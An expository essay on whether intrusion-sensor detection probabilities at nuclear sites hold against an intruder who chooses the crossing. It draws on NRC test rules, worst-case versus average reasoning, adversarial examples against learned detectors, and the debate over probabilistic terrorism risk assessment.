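# Whether detection probability is meaningful against an adversary who chooses inputs

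## What is a detection probability and how is it measured at a nuclear site?

Physical protection is the branch of security engineering that defends sites such as nuclear plants against thieves, saboteurs and other intruders. Engineers in the field rate an intrusion sensor by its detection probability, which is the chance that it raises an alarm when a stated kind of intrusion takes place under stated conditions. They measure this by sending people across the sensor repeatedly and counting the alarms. Unlike those testers, a real intruder wants the sensor to miss and can choose where, when and how to cross. This problem is old, but machine learning has made it more pressing because machine-learning detectors can have misses that ordinary trials never reveal.

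### From alarm to response

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the country's civilian reactors and fuel plants and sets the rules for guarding them. Its *Perimeter Intrusion Alarm Systems* (2023), a draft guide for licensees, follows Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, in dividing physical protection into detection, delay and response. Sensors and guards detect the intruder. Fences, walls and locked doors then slow the intruder down while an armed force moves into position. A barrier gains the defenders time only if an alarm sounds before the intruder breaks through it.

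When a sensor sends an alarm, a person has to find out what set it off, usually by looking at camera pictures in an alarm station. This step is called assessment. Many alarms have innocent causes. The NRC's *Perimeter Intrusion Alarm Systems* (1997), the version of the guide still in force, defines a nuisance alarm as one with an identified cause that poses no threat, such as blowing paper, and a false alarm as one without any apparent cause. The design goal is at most one of each per zone per day. Even at that rate, a perimeter of twenty zones could produce forty alarms a day with no intruder present, so a site cannot simply raise the sensitivity until no intruder gets past.

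The US Department of Energy, which is responsible for the government's own nuclear sites, uses the word "detection" differently from the NRC. *Topical Report for DMA* (Horowitz, 2026) explains that the Department calls the NRC's "detection" "sensing", and uses "detection" for sensing followed by assessment. If a sensor raises an alarm at 90 per cent of intrusions, and operators judge 95 per cent of those alarms correctly, the probability of detection is 0.90 for the NRC, which counts only the alarm, and 0.855 for the Department, which also counts the assessment.

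No site can withstand every conceivable attack, so the government specifies the adversary that a nuclear site must be able to defeat. This official description is called the design basis threat. *Advancing Nuclear Security* (Pickrell, Abdelhaq and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a standardised adversary model that fixes the number of attackers and their likely characteristics. Current regulations contain one such threat for radiological sabotage and another for theft or diversion of nuclear material, according to the NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposed revision of the rules. The NRC does not publish its detailed guidance on how to apply these threats.

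A vulnerability assessment is the analysis of whether a site's detection, delay and response would together stop that adversary. Byrum, Pickrell and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of Physical Security Modeling and Simulation in the Vulnerability Assessment Process*, set out how analysts go about it. They define the targets and the threat, put figures on each sensor, barrier and guard response, preferably from tests at the site, and then work through the paths and scenarios that an attacker might use. The result is a probability of system effectiveness:

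PE = PI × PN

Here PI is the probability that the alarm comes early enough for the guards to interrupt the attack, and PN is the probability that guards who interrupt the attack gain control of the attackers. PE is conditional on an attack, so it does not include an estimate of how often attacks happen.

Detection probability is an input to the probability of interruption (PI), which counts only alarms that come early enough for the guards to respond. Byrum and colleagues illustrate the timing with invented figures of 53 seconds to assess an alarm and pass it on, and 140 seconds for the guards to reach their positions and make ready. On those figures, an alarm is useful only if the remaining barriers and distance will delay the intruders for at least 193 seconds. The critical detection point is the last place on a path where enough delay remains. For the final estimate, Byrum and colleagues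 recommend putting the detection probabilities straight into a combat simulation and running each scenario several hundred times. Detection at each sensor is random in the simulation, so in some runs the intruders cross unnoticed. An error in the detection probability therefore directly affects the estimate of whether the site can defend itself.

### What thirty alarms in thirty trials establish

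Suppose that a sensor has some fixed but unknown probability p of raising an alarm in each trial, and that the trials are independent of one another. The chance of n alarms in n trials is then p^n. With a low p a perfect record would be a remarkable piece of luck, and the usual convention is to stop believing in luck at 5 per cent. Setting p^n = 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95 per cent lower bound:

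p = 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 30 this comes to 0.905. A sensor with a detection probability below this would alarm in all thirty tests less than 5 per cent of the time. Engineers round the result and write it as "90 per cent probability of detection at 95 per cent confidence".

The bound is a lower limit on the detection probability, and it depends on the amount of testing as much as on the sensor. A sensor that misses only one crossing in ten thousand gets the same 0.905 after thirty successes, because thirty trials cannot support a higher figure. Sixty perfect trials would raise the bound to 0.951, and a claim of 0.99 requires 299 perfect trials.

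The 95 per cent confidence level means that testers who follow this procedure and report the bound each time will overstate p in at most 5 per cent of cases over the long run. It accounts for chance variation in a small sample, but not for differences between the thirty trials and the intrusion that the site's operators fear. If the testers crossed only on dry days, p is the probability of detection on dry days. And if a sensor reacts the same way every time to an identical crossing, thirty such crossings provide hardly more information than one, yet the formula still gives 0.905.

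A sensor's detection probability, p, is an average over the crossings and conditions in its test programme. Somebody chose these and how often each would appear in the trials. Those frequencies make up the test distribution, and the same sensor can have a different p if the mix of crossings changes.

Real test records also contain misses and small samples. Byrum and colleagues advise running enough tests for 95 per cent confidence. Where a site has too few, they advise using the adjusted Wald interval, an approximate method that gives a low value, a high value and a best estimate. In their hypothetical example, microwave sensors that miss 2 crossings in 20 get a low value of 0.67, a high value of 0.98 and a best estimate of 0.86. They also want simulations to use actual performance rather than a threshold, so a site that has shown only "at least 0.90" has, strictly, not yet measured the value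 to put in its simulation.

### The test rules in Regulatory Guide 5.44

The goal of a 90 per cent detection probability at 95 per cent confidence appears in the 1997 guide, Regulatory Guide 5.44, Revision 3. The guide is advisory, and licensees may propose other methods. Its standard intruder is a person weighing at least 35 kilograms who walks, runs, jumps, crawls or rolls through the perimeter. The NRC glossary specifies speeds for some of these movements, from about 5 metres per second for running to about 3 centimetres per second for crawling. Licensees divide the perimeter into segments, normally no longer than 100 metres, and test each one separately.

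Sites can test in one of two ways. In the first, somebody crosses every segment at least once a week as a simple check that the alarm works, after telling the alarm stations that a test is coming. The site also runs a full performance test of thirty crossings per segment at least twice a year and after any repair or outage. In the second, the site spreads the performance test over the year, with one demanding crossing a week. If it records fifty detections in the 52 weeks, it doesn't need a separate performance test. After three misses, the count restarts at zero.

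If a segment misses one of the thirty crossings and the site finds no fault in the equipment, the site may run ten more trials. The first three columns below come from the guide's table of acceptable totals, and the other two follow from the exact binomial distribution.

| Trials | Detections needed | Misses allowed | 95% lower bound on p | Confidence that p is at least 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
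| 30 | 30 | 0 | 0.905 | 96% |
| 40 | 39 | 1 | 0.887 | 92% |
| 50 | 48 | 2 | 0.879 | 89% |

Only the perfect record meets the stated goal. With one miss, a site would need 46 trials in total to meet it, and with two misses it would need 61. The second chance also makes the test easier to pass. A segment whose true detection probability is exactly 0.90 would pass at thirty trials about 4 per cent of the time, and allowing it to pass at either thirty or forty raises that to about 9 per cent. These shortfalls are small, and a site could remove them with a few more crossings.

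The choice of crossings matters more. Before the thirty trials, the testers must identify the segment's most vulnerable area and the approach most likely to get through it. They then make all thirty crossings at that area, using a combination of the applicable approaches, and repeat the hardest one more often if they cannot divide the trials equally. The NRC adds that bad weather may be a particularly good time for a realistic test. Only the order in which the testers take the segments is random, so that morning or afternoon conditions do not always favour the same segment.

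These testers cross where they expect the sensor to do worst, whereas a statistician estimating an average would sample crossings at random from some population of intrusions. If the testers have judged the weak spot correctly, the figure measured there is a cautious one for the rest of the segment, but thirty alarms at the wrong spot will not reveal a mistake. If the tests mix several approaches, the lower bound applies to the mixture. With six approaches and five successes for each, the lower bound for any single approach is only 0.55.

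The NRC looked beyond the average intruder because its regulations for power reactors presume adversaries who are "determined and knowledgeable", according to the NRC guide. The guide also warns that any sensor system may have design vulnerabilities that a knowledgeable intruder could use.

In the *Regulatory Guide Periodic Review*, NRC staff call the document technically out of date and note that it does not account for new technologies that need different approaches to testing. Yet section 3 of the 2023 draft, the proposed Revision 4, keeps the old procedure almost word for word, including the goal, the table and the search for the most vulnerable area. The changes in that section are minor, such as a check that the zone has no active alarm before a test starts. For new kinds of system, the draft repeats the 1997 demand for performance tests by the licensee and a qualified independent body,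 such as a national laboratory, but gives no method for those tests.

No final Revision 4 had been published by September 2026. Horowitz described it in April as forthcoming, but on 8 September the NRC's list of such guides, *Materials and Plant Protection (Division 5)*, still gave October 1997 as the date of the latest issue. Revision 4 is also not among the thirteen documents in the NRC's *Draft Regulatory Guides* (2026), which accompanied the proposed rule in June. That rule would move physical security from prescriptive requirements towards performance-based criteria. Pickrell and colleagues want licensees to be able to justify changes to a security plan by showing that PE stays above a set minimum. Either change would make measured probabilities matter more than they do now.

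### Learned detectors

Most of the sensors in the 1997 guide work on a simple physical principle. A microwave link sends a beam from a transmitter to a receiver, and an intruder who enters the beam changes the amount of energy that arrives. A taut-wire fence raises an alarm when something cuts a wire or pushes it aside. Many of these devices also filter the signal electronically, so the physics rarely explains their behaviour completely, but it does let an engineer reason about untested cases. For example, a harder push moves the wire further. *Intrusion Detection Systems and Subsystems* (Bowen, Sohinki and Potter, 2017), the NRC's handbook on such equipment, includes a crawl test for microwave sensors that uses an aluminium sphere in place of a person. The substitution makes sense because the sensor responds to any disturbance in microwave energy, whether or not a person causes it.

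A learned detector gets its decision rule from data through machine learning. A camera system that recognises people is a typical example. Its developers collect many pictures and label the ones that contain a person. An optimisation program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, often many millions of them, until its outputs agree well with the labels. In operation, the model gives each new picture a score, and the system raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

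No one writes a definition of a person for a learned detector. Its rule can be very accurate on pictures like those in its training data, but for other pictures an engineer usually has no simple principle for predicting the result. A person may score high in one posture and low in a slightly different one. Not all detection software is learned. A video motion detector can compare successive frames by a rule that a programmer wrote, and Horowitz describes Sandia's Deliberate Motion Analytics, which combines several sensors, simply as an algorithm.

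An adversarial example is an input that someone deliberately chooses or alters to make a learned model give the wrong output, often through a change that a human would think irrelevant. For a learned detector at a perimeter, the error of interest is a miss, in which an intruder is in view but no alarm follows.

Such inputs may be so rare among ordinary crossings that thirty trials, or even three thousand, would be unlikely to include one. Their rarity does not matter to an intruder who has already found one. A microwave beam with a weak spot that the testers overlooked has a milder form of the same problem. Suppose a segment has passed its thirty trials and the vulnerability assessment lists its detection probability as 0.90. Does that figure have any bearing on the chance of catching someone who has studied the sensor and chosen the crossing accordingly? If not, is there another probability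 that does?

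## Does a detection probability belong to the sensor or to the sensor and the intruder together?

A vulnerability assessment that lists 0.90 beside a sensor treats detection probability as a property of the device, like its weight. On this view, the sensor has that probability before anyone tests it, the thirty crossings measure it, and it applies to every later intruder. Alternatively, the probability describes a sensor together with a person crossing it in a particular way, so it can change with the way of crossing even if the sensor stays the same.

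Sandia teaches that detection probability belongs to the sensor and the intruder together. *Introduction to Interior and Exterior Sensors* (Bishop, 2008), a Sandia training module, lists the conditions on which it depends. Some concern the equipment and its surroundings, such as the hardware, installation, sensitivity setting, maintenance and weather. Others concern the intruder, including the target's size and speed and whether the person walks, jumps or tunnels. Sandia's instructors also tell students that detection probability depends on the adversary's capabilities and can't be determined without a defined threat. They warn that salespeople often quote a figure such as 0.97 without explaining how it was measured, and that such a number is useless without a good description of the test. They recommend testing in an environment like the site's own, with people whose abilities and equipment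 match those of the expected adversary.

A detection probability could depend on conditions and still belong to the sensor. A car's braking distance depends on the road, and drivers still speak of it as a property of the car. Unlike a wet road, however, an intruder can look for the crossing that the sensor handles worst.

### Average and worst case

A strategy *a* is everything the intruder chooses that can affect the sensor, such as place, time, movement and appearance. The detection probability p(a) is the share of crossings that set off the alarm, over many crossings that all use strategy *a*. The result can vary between these crossings because the intruder does not control the wind, the electrical noise in the sensor or exactly where each foot lands.

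If Q(a) is the frequency of strategy a in the test distribution, and the frequencies add up to 1, then

average detection probability = Σ Q(a) p(a)

An intruder who knows the sensor well is not bound by these frequencies. Let A be the strategy set, which contains the strategies that the assessment counts as open to the adversary. Then

worst-case detection probability = min p(a), over all a in A

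(If A contains infinitely many strategies, there may be no single lowest value, and the greatest lower bound takes its place.)

The worst case never exceeds the average, whatever test distribution the testers use on A. To see why, call the worst case m. Every strategy in A has p(a) ≥ m. Multiply each of these inequalities by Q(a), which is never negative, and add them up:

Σ Q(a) p(a) ≥ m Σ Q(a) = m

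The test average equals m, the detection probability that the best-informed intruder faces, only if every tested strategy has a detection probability of exactly m. Otherwise the average is higher. The proof requires Q to lie within A, because the average can fall below m if the tests include crossings that no adversary in the assessment could perform.

### One sensor, four strategies

The gap between the two quantities can be large even when the test results look excellent. Take a sensor that faces four strategies.

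| Strategy | Detection probability p(a) | Share of tests Q(a) | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.3960 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.3920 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.19 | 0.1843 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.0020 |
| All | | 1.00 | 0.9743 |

The average detection probability is 0.974, but an informed intruder uses strategy 4, which the sensor detects with probability 0.20.

Suppose the site runs thirty random trials with these frequencies. Each trial has a 0.01 chance of using strategy 4, so the chance that it never comes up is 0.99^30, or 0.74. The chance of a perfect record, thirty alarms in thirty trials, is 0.9743^30, or 0.46. About 94 per cent of these perfect records would contain no crossing by strategy 4.

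After a perfect record, the site would report a lower bound of 0.905. That bound is correct for the average detection probability, which is actually 0.974. It would be a mistake to read it as the chance of catching an intruder who has studied the sensor, because that chance is less than a quarter of the reported figure.

If the testers instead use each strategy equally often, the average detection probability falls to 0.785, and the chance of detecting all thirty crossings falls from 46 per cent to about 7 in 10,000, although the sensor has not changed. Testers who followed the NRC procedure and correctly identified strategy 4 as the hardest to detect would need very few crossings to expose the weakness, since two attempts would produce at least one miss 96 per cent of the time.

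Not every intruder is well informed. One who chooses strategy a with probability R(a) is detected with probability Σ R(a) p(a), which lies between the lowest and highest p(a). The test average is guaranteed to equal this probability only if R is the same as Q or p(a) is the same for every strategy. Estimating R is a separate problem, but an intruder has no reason to choose strategies in the proportions used in the test.

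### Popper's dice and the choice of a reference class

Philosophers of probability have argued over a similar question about dice. According to the frequency interpretation, the probability of a six is the share of sixes in a very long sequence of throws, and a single throw has that probability because it belongs to the sequence. Karl Popper's *Realism and the Aim of Science* (1996) gives a counterexample. A long sequence consists of throws of a loaded die that shows a six a quarter of the time, except for two or three throws of a fair die. Those few throws leave the overall frequency at 1/4, yet the probability of a six on each of them is 1/6.

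A frequency theorist can reply that the three fair throws also belong to another sequence, that of throws with a fair die. Popper, who had once held the frequency view, answers that no such sequence has taken place. There are only three fair throws, and a six cannot come up in exactly one-sixth of them. The 1/6 refers to the throws that a fair die *would* produce if someone went on throwing it. He concludes that probability belongs to the conditions that generate a result, and he calls it a propensity, meaning their tendency to produce certain frequencies.

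The conditions include more than the die. Popper describes propensities as "relational properties of the total objective situation" and compares them to Newtonian forces, which act between at least two bodies. A penny is less likely to land heads on soft sand or mud than on a tennis court, because on sand it can come to rest on its edge.

Strategy 4 corresponds to the fair die. It makes up one crossing in a hundred and barely moves the average, but it has its own detection probability of 0.20. The average is still useful to some people. In Popper's example, a gambler who knows that the sequence contains a few fair throws, but not which ones, does well over a long run by betting at odds close to 1/4. Someone predicting the number of alarms in next year's tests would do equally well with 0.974. The informed intruder is like a gambler who can tell the dice apart and bets only on throws of the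 fair one.

Suppes (1974), in *Popper's Analysis of Probability in Quantum Mechanics*, agrees that a propensity does not belong to the object alone, but finds the theory badly worked out. He can state a theorem connecting each of the classical, frequency and subjective interpretations with the standard axioms of probability, but knows of none for propensities. This is a serious complaint against a general theory of probability, but the argument about sensors does not depend on having one. An engineer can define p(a) as a long-run frequency, as long as the intruder's strategy stays fixed from one crossing to the next. Popper observes that most frequency theorists had always taken fixed conditions of this kind for granted.

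The remaining difficulty is choosing which conditions to fix. A single crossing belongs to many classes, such as crossings of this segment, crossings at night, and crossings on hands and knees at night in the rain. Each class may have a different alarm rate, so the detection probability can depend on how the crossing is described. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Alan Hájek (2007) argues that it affects every interpretation of probability informative enough to guide action, although it was usually thought to affect only the frequency interpretation. He proposes treating conditional probability as the basic notion, so that a probability is always the probability of one thing given another. p(a) is a conditional probability of this kind. Hájek concedes that anyone who has to act must still decide which condition to use.

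Better statistics will not remove that decision. Roth and Tolbert (2025) argue in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning* that statistical tools can reduce the reference class problem across many predictions but cannot solve it for an individual case. An armed attack on a nuclear plant is an extreme example of an individual case.

For an intrusion sensor, though, a practical rule is to describe a strategy in as much detail as the intruder can control, and no more. Suppose crawling comes in ten equally common variants, nine of which always cause an alarm and one of which never does. The detection probability is 0.90 for an intruder who can choose to crawl but can't control which variant results, and zero for one who can produce the undetected variant at will.

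The rule matters especially for a learned detector, which normally gives the same output whenever it receives the same picture. If a strategy specified every pixel, p(a) could only be 0 or 1, and a single missed picture in A would bring the worst case to zero. No real intruder has that much control over what a camera records. Light, distance, camera noise and small variations in posture make the result uncertain, so p(a) takes values between 0 and 1.

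### When one number would be enough

The case for treating detection probability as a property of the sensor is strongest when p(a) hardly varies. If the highest and lowest values over A differ by at most d, then every average over A is within d of the worst case, and so is the probability of detecting any particular intruder, however well informed. When d is 0.02, it makes little difference who the intruder is or how the testers chose their crossings. This would be true of the example without strategy 4, because the other three values range only from 0.97 to 0.99. Similarly, a catalogue can list a single weight for an object even though the object weighs slightly less at the equator than at the poles.

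To establish that d is small, testers need a separate record for each strategy, because a pooled count of alarms mixes the strategies together. If the sensor detected all thirty crossings for each of six strategies, 180 crossings in all, testers could claim with 95 per cent confidence that all six have a detection probability of at least 0.90. A strategy with a lower probability would produce thirty alarms in thirty trials less than 5 per cent of the time. If the claim is true, all six values lie between 0.90 and 1, so d cannot exceed 0.10.

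Testing every strategy soon becomes a burden. If the testers also want to cover five places and three speeds, the six approaches become ninety strategies and the 180 crossings become 2,700. With a conventional sensor, physics can reduce the work. A taut wire that reacts to a light push will also react to a heavy one, so testers can concentrate on light pushes. The NRC's 35-kilogram minimum weight for its standard intruder makes sense for the same reason, provided heavier people are easier for the sensor to detect. Such reasoning can miss local faults, so the NRC's draft guide includes a check in each segment for dead spots in the protected zone.

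For a learned detector, engineers can seldom fill in untested results this way. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, a critique of how machine-learning researchers study deliberate attacks, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) write that learned functions can fail in counterintuitive ways that do not resemble past failures of people or ordinary software. Developers may also miss these failures when they measure the error rate on held-out data, which come from the same source as the training data but are not used in training. In an early and influential result that Gilmer and colleagues recount, Szegedy and colleagues made small changes to the pixels of images that a leading recognition model had labelled correctly. The model then gave different labels, although people typically could not see the changes.

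If detection probability can fall from nearly 1 to nearly 0 between two inputs that look alike, good results for a slow walk and a fast walk do not guarantee good results at the speeds in between. Testing every combination is also impractical. If twenty features of a person's appearance and movement matter to the detector, and each has only two possible settings, there are 1,048,576 combinations, and testing each one thirty times would take more than 31 million crossings.

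Conventional equipment is not entirely free of this problem. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an adversary may also fool a hand-written classification rule, and that disguise and camouflage work on human guards. Still, a modest set of tests and an understanding of the mechanism may justify a single detection probability for a taut wire. Ordinary crossings do not supply the evidence needed to claim that a camera model's p(a) is nearly constant over a large A.

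### An adversary who can do anything

The worst-case detection probability may seem too harsh to be useful, even if the average is too generous. Adding strategies to A can lower this minimum but never raise it. An adversary without limits could cut the sensor's power or have an accomplice in the alarm station. If A includes all such strategies, the worst-case detection probability is zero for every sensor on the market, so a buyer cannot use it to choose between them.

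Stating what the adversary may do resolves this problem. Gilmer and colleagues call for a threat model, which is an explicit account of the attacker's goals, knowledge and possible actions, and of who moves first. For them, a useful threat model must also be non-trivial, meaning that no practical attack or defence always succeeds under it. They sort the restrictions on an attacker's input into five kinds.

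| Kind of input | What the attacker may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | Alter an input that chance has supplied, so slightly that no human can tell | They found no compelling one |
| Content-preserving change | Alter such an input visibly, but keep its content | An illegal stream of a boxing match that has to get past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Supply anything that looks genuine to a human | A disguise that has to satisfy guards as well as a face-recognition camera |
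| Content-constrained input | Supply anything that carries a required content | Spam that still has to deliver its advertisement |
| Unconstrained input | Supply anything at all | An attempt to unlock a stolen phone |

An intruder at a perimeter most resembles the spammer. The intruder has to get across but can choose nearly everything else about the crossing. If guards are watching the same ground, the crossing may also have to look innocent.

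A strategy set can be too small as well as too large. Gilmer and colleagues found that well over fifty papers on defending learned models had tested them only against small changes to randomly drawn images. Many of these papers cited security as their motive, but attackers of real systems rarely face such a restriction. A popular example was a stop sign with subtle alterations that a self-driving car would misread. Gilmer and colleagues point out that someone who wanted cars to miss the sign could knock it over. The minimum detection probability over subtle alterations is the worst case for that set, but it is of little use to the car's designers if the attacker has easier options outside that set.

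A threat model must also specify which conditions the attacker chooses and which are left to chance. The papers that Gilmer and colleagues criticise usually report a robustness score that combines the two. The tester draws images at random, searches for the worst small change to each, and averages the results. Gilmer and colleagues stress that this average over starting images is not a worst-case guarantee.

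The same question arises with weather at a perimeter. Suppose that an intruder has two routes, that wet and dry days are equally common, and that the detection probabilities are as follows:

| | Dry day | Wet day |
|---|---|---|
| Route 1 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Route 2 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

An intruder who must choose a route before knowing the weather does best with route 1 and faces an average detection probability of 0.675. An intruder who can check the weather first takes route 2 on a dry day and route 1 on a wet one, which lowers the average to 0.50. An intruder who can wait for rain takes route 1 and faces 0.40. All three figures are worst cases for the same sensor, and they differ only in what the intruder knows and controls.

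The order of moves also affects whether to use the average or the worst case. Gilmer and colleagues note that if an attacker chooses a method without reference to the defender's model, that method produces a fixed distribution of inputs. The defender can collect samples from it and train a new model on them, and the average over that distribution would then be the right measure of performance. At a perimeter, the defender usually moves first by installing a sensor, which may stay in place for years while an intruder studies it.

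Nuclear regulation already uses a design basis threat to limit the adversary being considered. The NRC's draft guide recommends that licensees test their equipment against any applicable capabilities in that threat. The guide also shows how particular strategies can be included or excluded. A site needs a tunnel detection system if it has determined that tunnelling is a threat there, and the usual detection goal then applies to that system. For attempts to bridge a detection zone, licensees should either be able to observe the attempt in good time or justify to the NRC why it could not succeed.

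These rules suit the sensors for which the NRC wrote them. The design goal describes an intruder by weight and manner of movement, which are sensible variables for a microwave beam or a taut wire. It leaves out appearance, including clothing. A camera model that recognises people may depend heavily on appearance, so assessing one requires a new description of A. Someone would have to decide, for instance, whether the intruder may wear anything or only what a person could wear near the site without attracting attention.

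Even with a carefully drawn strategy set, a learned detector's worst-case detection probability may be close to zero. The detector may still be useful. Gilmer and colleagues describe statistical malware detection, where operators often assume that a motivated attacker can fool the detector but still use it against attackers who have little incentive to try. A detector can also be useful if it relies on features that are hard for an attacker to change. An assessor can account for this difficulty by limiting A to strategies that an adversary with a stated budget, skill and preparation time could carry out. The worst case then applies to that adversary, and the same sensor may have a lower detection probability against a better-funded one.

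## Can probabilities be assigned to what an adversary will choose?

An assessor who finds the worst case too severe can average over strategies instead, but each strategy then needs a weight. The test distribution supplies weights, but they describe what the testers did, so weights for a real intruder have to come from a forecast of what an intelligent person will choose, possibly after studying the site's defences and even the forecast itself. Game theorists were already arguing in the early 1980s about whether such forecasts make sense. Risk analysts resumed the argument after the attacks of September 2001, when the US government began to quantify the risk of terrorism.

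### Terrorist decisions as chance events

Probabilistic risk assessment, the method in dispute, was first used to analyze accidents in nuclear reactors. An analyst draws a tree of possible sequences of events, assigns a probability to each branch, and multiplies the probabilities along a path to find how likely that sequence is. For example, the analyst can use the history of similar pumps to estimate the probability that a pump fails to start.

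In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) used this method to rank 28 biological agents by the risk of a terrorist attack with each. Many of the 17 stages in its tree were decisions by the attackers, such as the choice of target, and experts gave them probabilities as they would for a mechanical failure. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the model at DHS's request in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) and recommended that nobody base decisions on it until DHS had corrected it. The reviewers had found mathematical errors, but they also objected in principle that, for decisions this complex, the probability of an adversary's choice should be "an output of analysis, not an input".

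The review's third chapter, *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment of 2006*, gives an example. Suppose that a discovery completely changed the estimated effects of one agent. Terrorists might then want it more or less than before, but the model would keep using the old probability that they would choose it. The reviewers wanted models in which attackers observe the defences and pursue their own aims. Such a model calculates the risk from hypothetical attackers who respond well to the defences, so its estimate errs on the side of caution without having to predict what terrorists will really do. The reviewers considered probability theory itself fully adequate for expressing uncertainty.

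Parnell, Borio and three colleagues, who had all served on the review committee, applied the criticism to 11 September 2001 in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008). They argue that experts using the DHS method beforehand would have given small probabilities to the choice of the World Trade Center and to the choice of airliners as weapons. Multiplying these together and then by the number of deaths would have made the risk look insignificant. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because any long list of detailed scenarios gives most of them a small probability. A stronger objection is that the attackers were looking for a plan that would work, so a weakly defended target should have received a higher probability, and the DHS tree had no way to make that adjustment.

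A report by another National Research Council committee, *Understanding and Managing Risk in Security Systems for the DOE Nuclear Weapons Complex* (2011), advises against using probabilistic risk assessment "at this time" to design security for the sites that hold US nuclear weapons and weapons material. The main reason is that the committee saw "no comprehensive analytical basis" for listing the ways in which an adversary might attack, or for estimating how likely each would be to succeed. Without a complete list of strategies, an analyst cannot tell how much probability to reserve for the missing ones. The committee still recommended using some of the method's tools to find vulnerabilities, together with creative ways of inventing attack scenarios. It judged its detailed findings too sensitive to publish, so the public version gives only part of the argument for its conclusion.

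Many analysts compress the risk of terrorism into a single product:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

The formula risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence multiplies the probability of an attack, the probability that an attack succeeds, and the resulting loss. Louis Anthony Cox criticised it in 2008. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox (2011) repeat two of his objections: the terms are poorly defined, and the formula omits correlations between them, which can reverse a ranking of risks.

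In a simple example, site A has a vulnerability of 0.8 on one day in four and zero on the others, which averages 0.2. Site B has a vulnerability of 0.3 every day. If attacks are equally frequent at both sites and would do equal damage, multiplying the averages makes B the riskier site. But if A's attackers can recognise the weak days and attack only then, they succeed 80 per cent of the time, and A is much riskier than B.

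### Weights that fail because the defender uses them

Suppose that a site has three routes to its target, and that its analysts publish the share of intruders they expect on each.

| Route | Detection probability | Published weight | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| East | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| West | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| All | | 1.00 | 0.55 |

The site can afford a second sensor that would raise the detection probability on one route to 0.90. With these weights, installing it in the north would add 0.28 to the average detection probability, compared with 0.06 in the east and 0.01 in the west. The site installs it in the north and reports an average of 0.83.

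Intruders who read the analysis or notice the new sensor now go east. If all of them do, the true weight of the east route becomes 1 and the detection probability is 0.60. The published weights may have been accurate when they were written, but they became false because the site acted on them. The sensor still raised the detection probability from 0.55 to 0.60, but that gain is 0.05 instead of the predicted 0.28.

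An attacker can respond to the forecast as well as to the sensor. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine experts who rank five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two because the defender may have prepared for them, avoids the bottom two as unlikely to work, and carries out the middle one. No ranking can be right about this attacker, because whatever the experts put first will not happen. Another attacker, unsure what would work, adopts whichever attack the defender's analysis rates most likely to succeed, so any ranking comes true, even one from a random number generator.

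Keeping the analysis secret would prevent both outcomes. It would not stop intruders from noticing a sensor and changing route.

### What the attacker can find out

Secrecy also offers no protection against an attacker who knows more than the analysts. In Brown and Cox's main example, an attacker has to choose between two plans. Both sides initially believe that plan A would succeed with probability 0.3 and plan B with probability 0.6. A conventional analysis predicts plan B with certainty, so the defender spends the whole defence budget against it.

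But suppose the attacker can discover in advance whether plan B would work. The attacker uses B if it would, which has probability 0.6, and otherwise falls back on plan A. On Brown and Cox's invented figures, defending only against B then saves an expected 540,000 lives, whereas dividing the budget saves 576,000. If the attacker can investigate both plans fully and prefers A when both would work, the probabilities become 0.3 for A, 0.42 for B and 0.28 for no attack.

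A defender who does not know what the attacker can investigate has only a set of possible probabilities for the attacker's choices. Brown and Cox advise choosing a defence that limits the loss under all of them.

Their example also shows that an attacker's private knowledge does not by itself rule out a forecast. The 0.4 and 0.6 are the defender's own probabilities for the attacker's choice. To calculate them, the defender only needs to know what the attacker could discover, not what the attacker actually discovered. An analyst who is unsure even of what the attacker could discover could give each possibility a probability and combine the results.

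Brown and Cox doubt that experts have the information to assign useful probabilities to an adversary's choices. They cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock for the finding that expert probabilities for conflicts and political decisions tend to be slightly less useful than random guesses. Barry Ezell, a defender of probabilistic methods, answered that a US military programme for predicting crises required 80 per cent accuracy. Brown and Cox replied with a published evaluation of the programme, which found that simple models could come close to that target largely by assuming that present conditions would continue. A model that relies only on this assumption misses every new outbreak of conflict, and it would likewise miss an attack on a nuclear site.

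### The case for assigning weights

Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt had set out their defence in a technical note that DHS (2008) commissioned in response to a draft of the National Research Council's review. Ezell and other colleagues published a longer version in 2010, the article that Brown and Cox attacked.

The note concedes that attack probabilities are by far the hardest numbers to assess in a terrorism analysis, and that they change with the defences. But it argues that every probability is conditional on something, including those for earthquakes and machinery. Analysts can start with existing defences and what intelligence agencies know about terrorists' aims and abilities, and can reassess the probabilities whenever the defences change. They can also compare the likelihood of different attacks when they cannot estimate absolute figures. For instance, many experts would agree that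 a radiological attack is more likely than one with a nuclear device, which is much harder to carry out.

Ezell and von Winterfeldt also polled seven prominent risk and decision analysts. Five agreed that probabilistic risk assessment and event trees are useful for terrorism. The other two had reservations about using them alone and wanted to add other methods. The experts did not necessarily know the DHS model, so the poll offers little support for that application. It does show that not everyone in the profession shared the view of the National Research Council's committee.

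Revising the weights only partly solves the problem of the three routes. The site could revise them after installing the northern sensor, and the new weights might be accurate, but it needs them before it buys the sensor so that it can compare its options. That comparison requires a separate set of weights for each defence the site might build, and it has no record of how intruders respond to defences it has not built.

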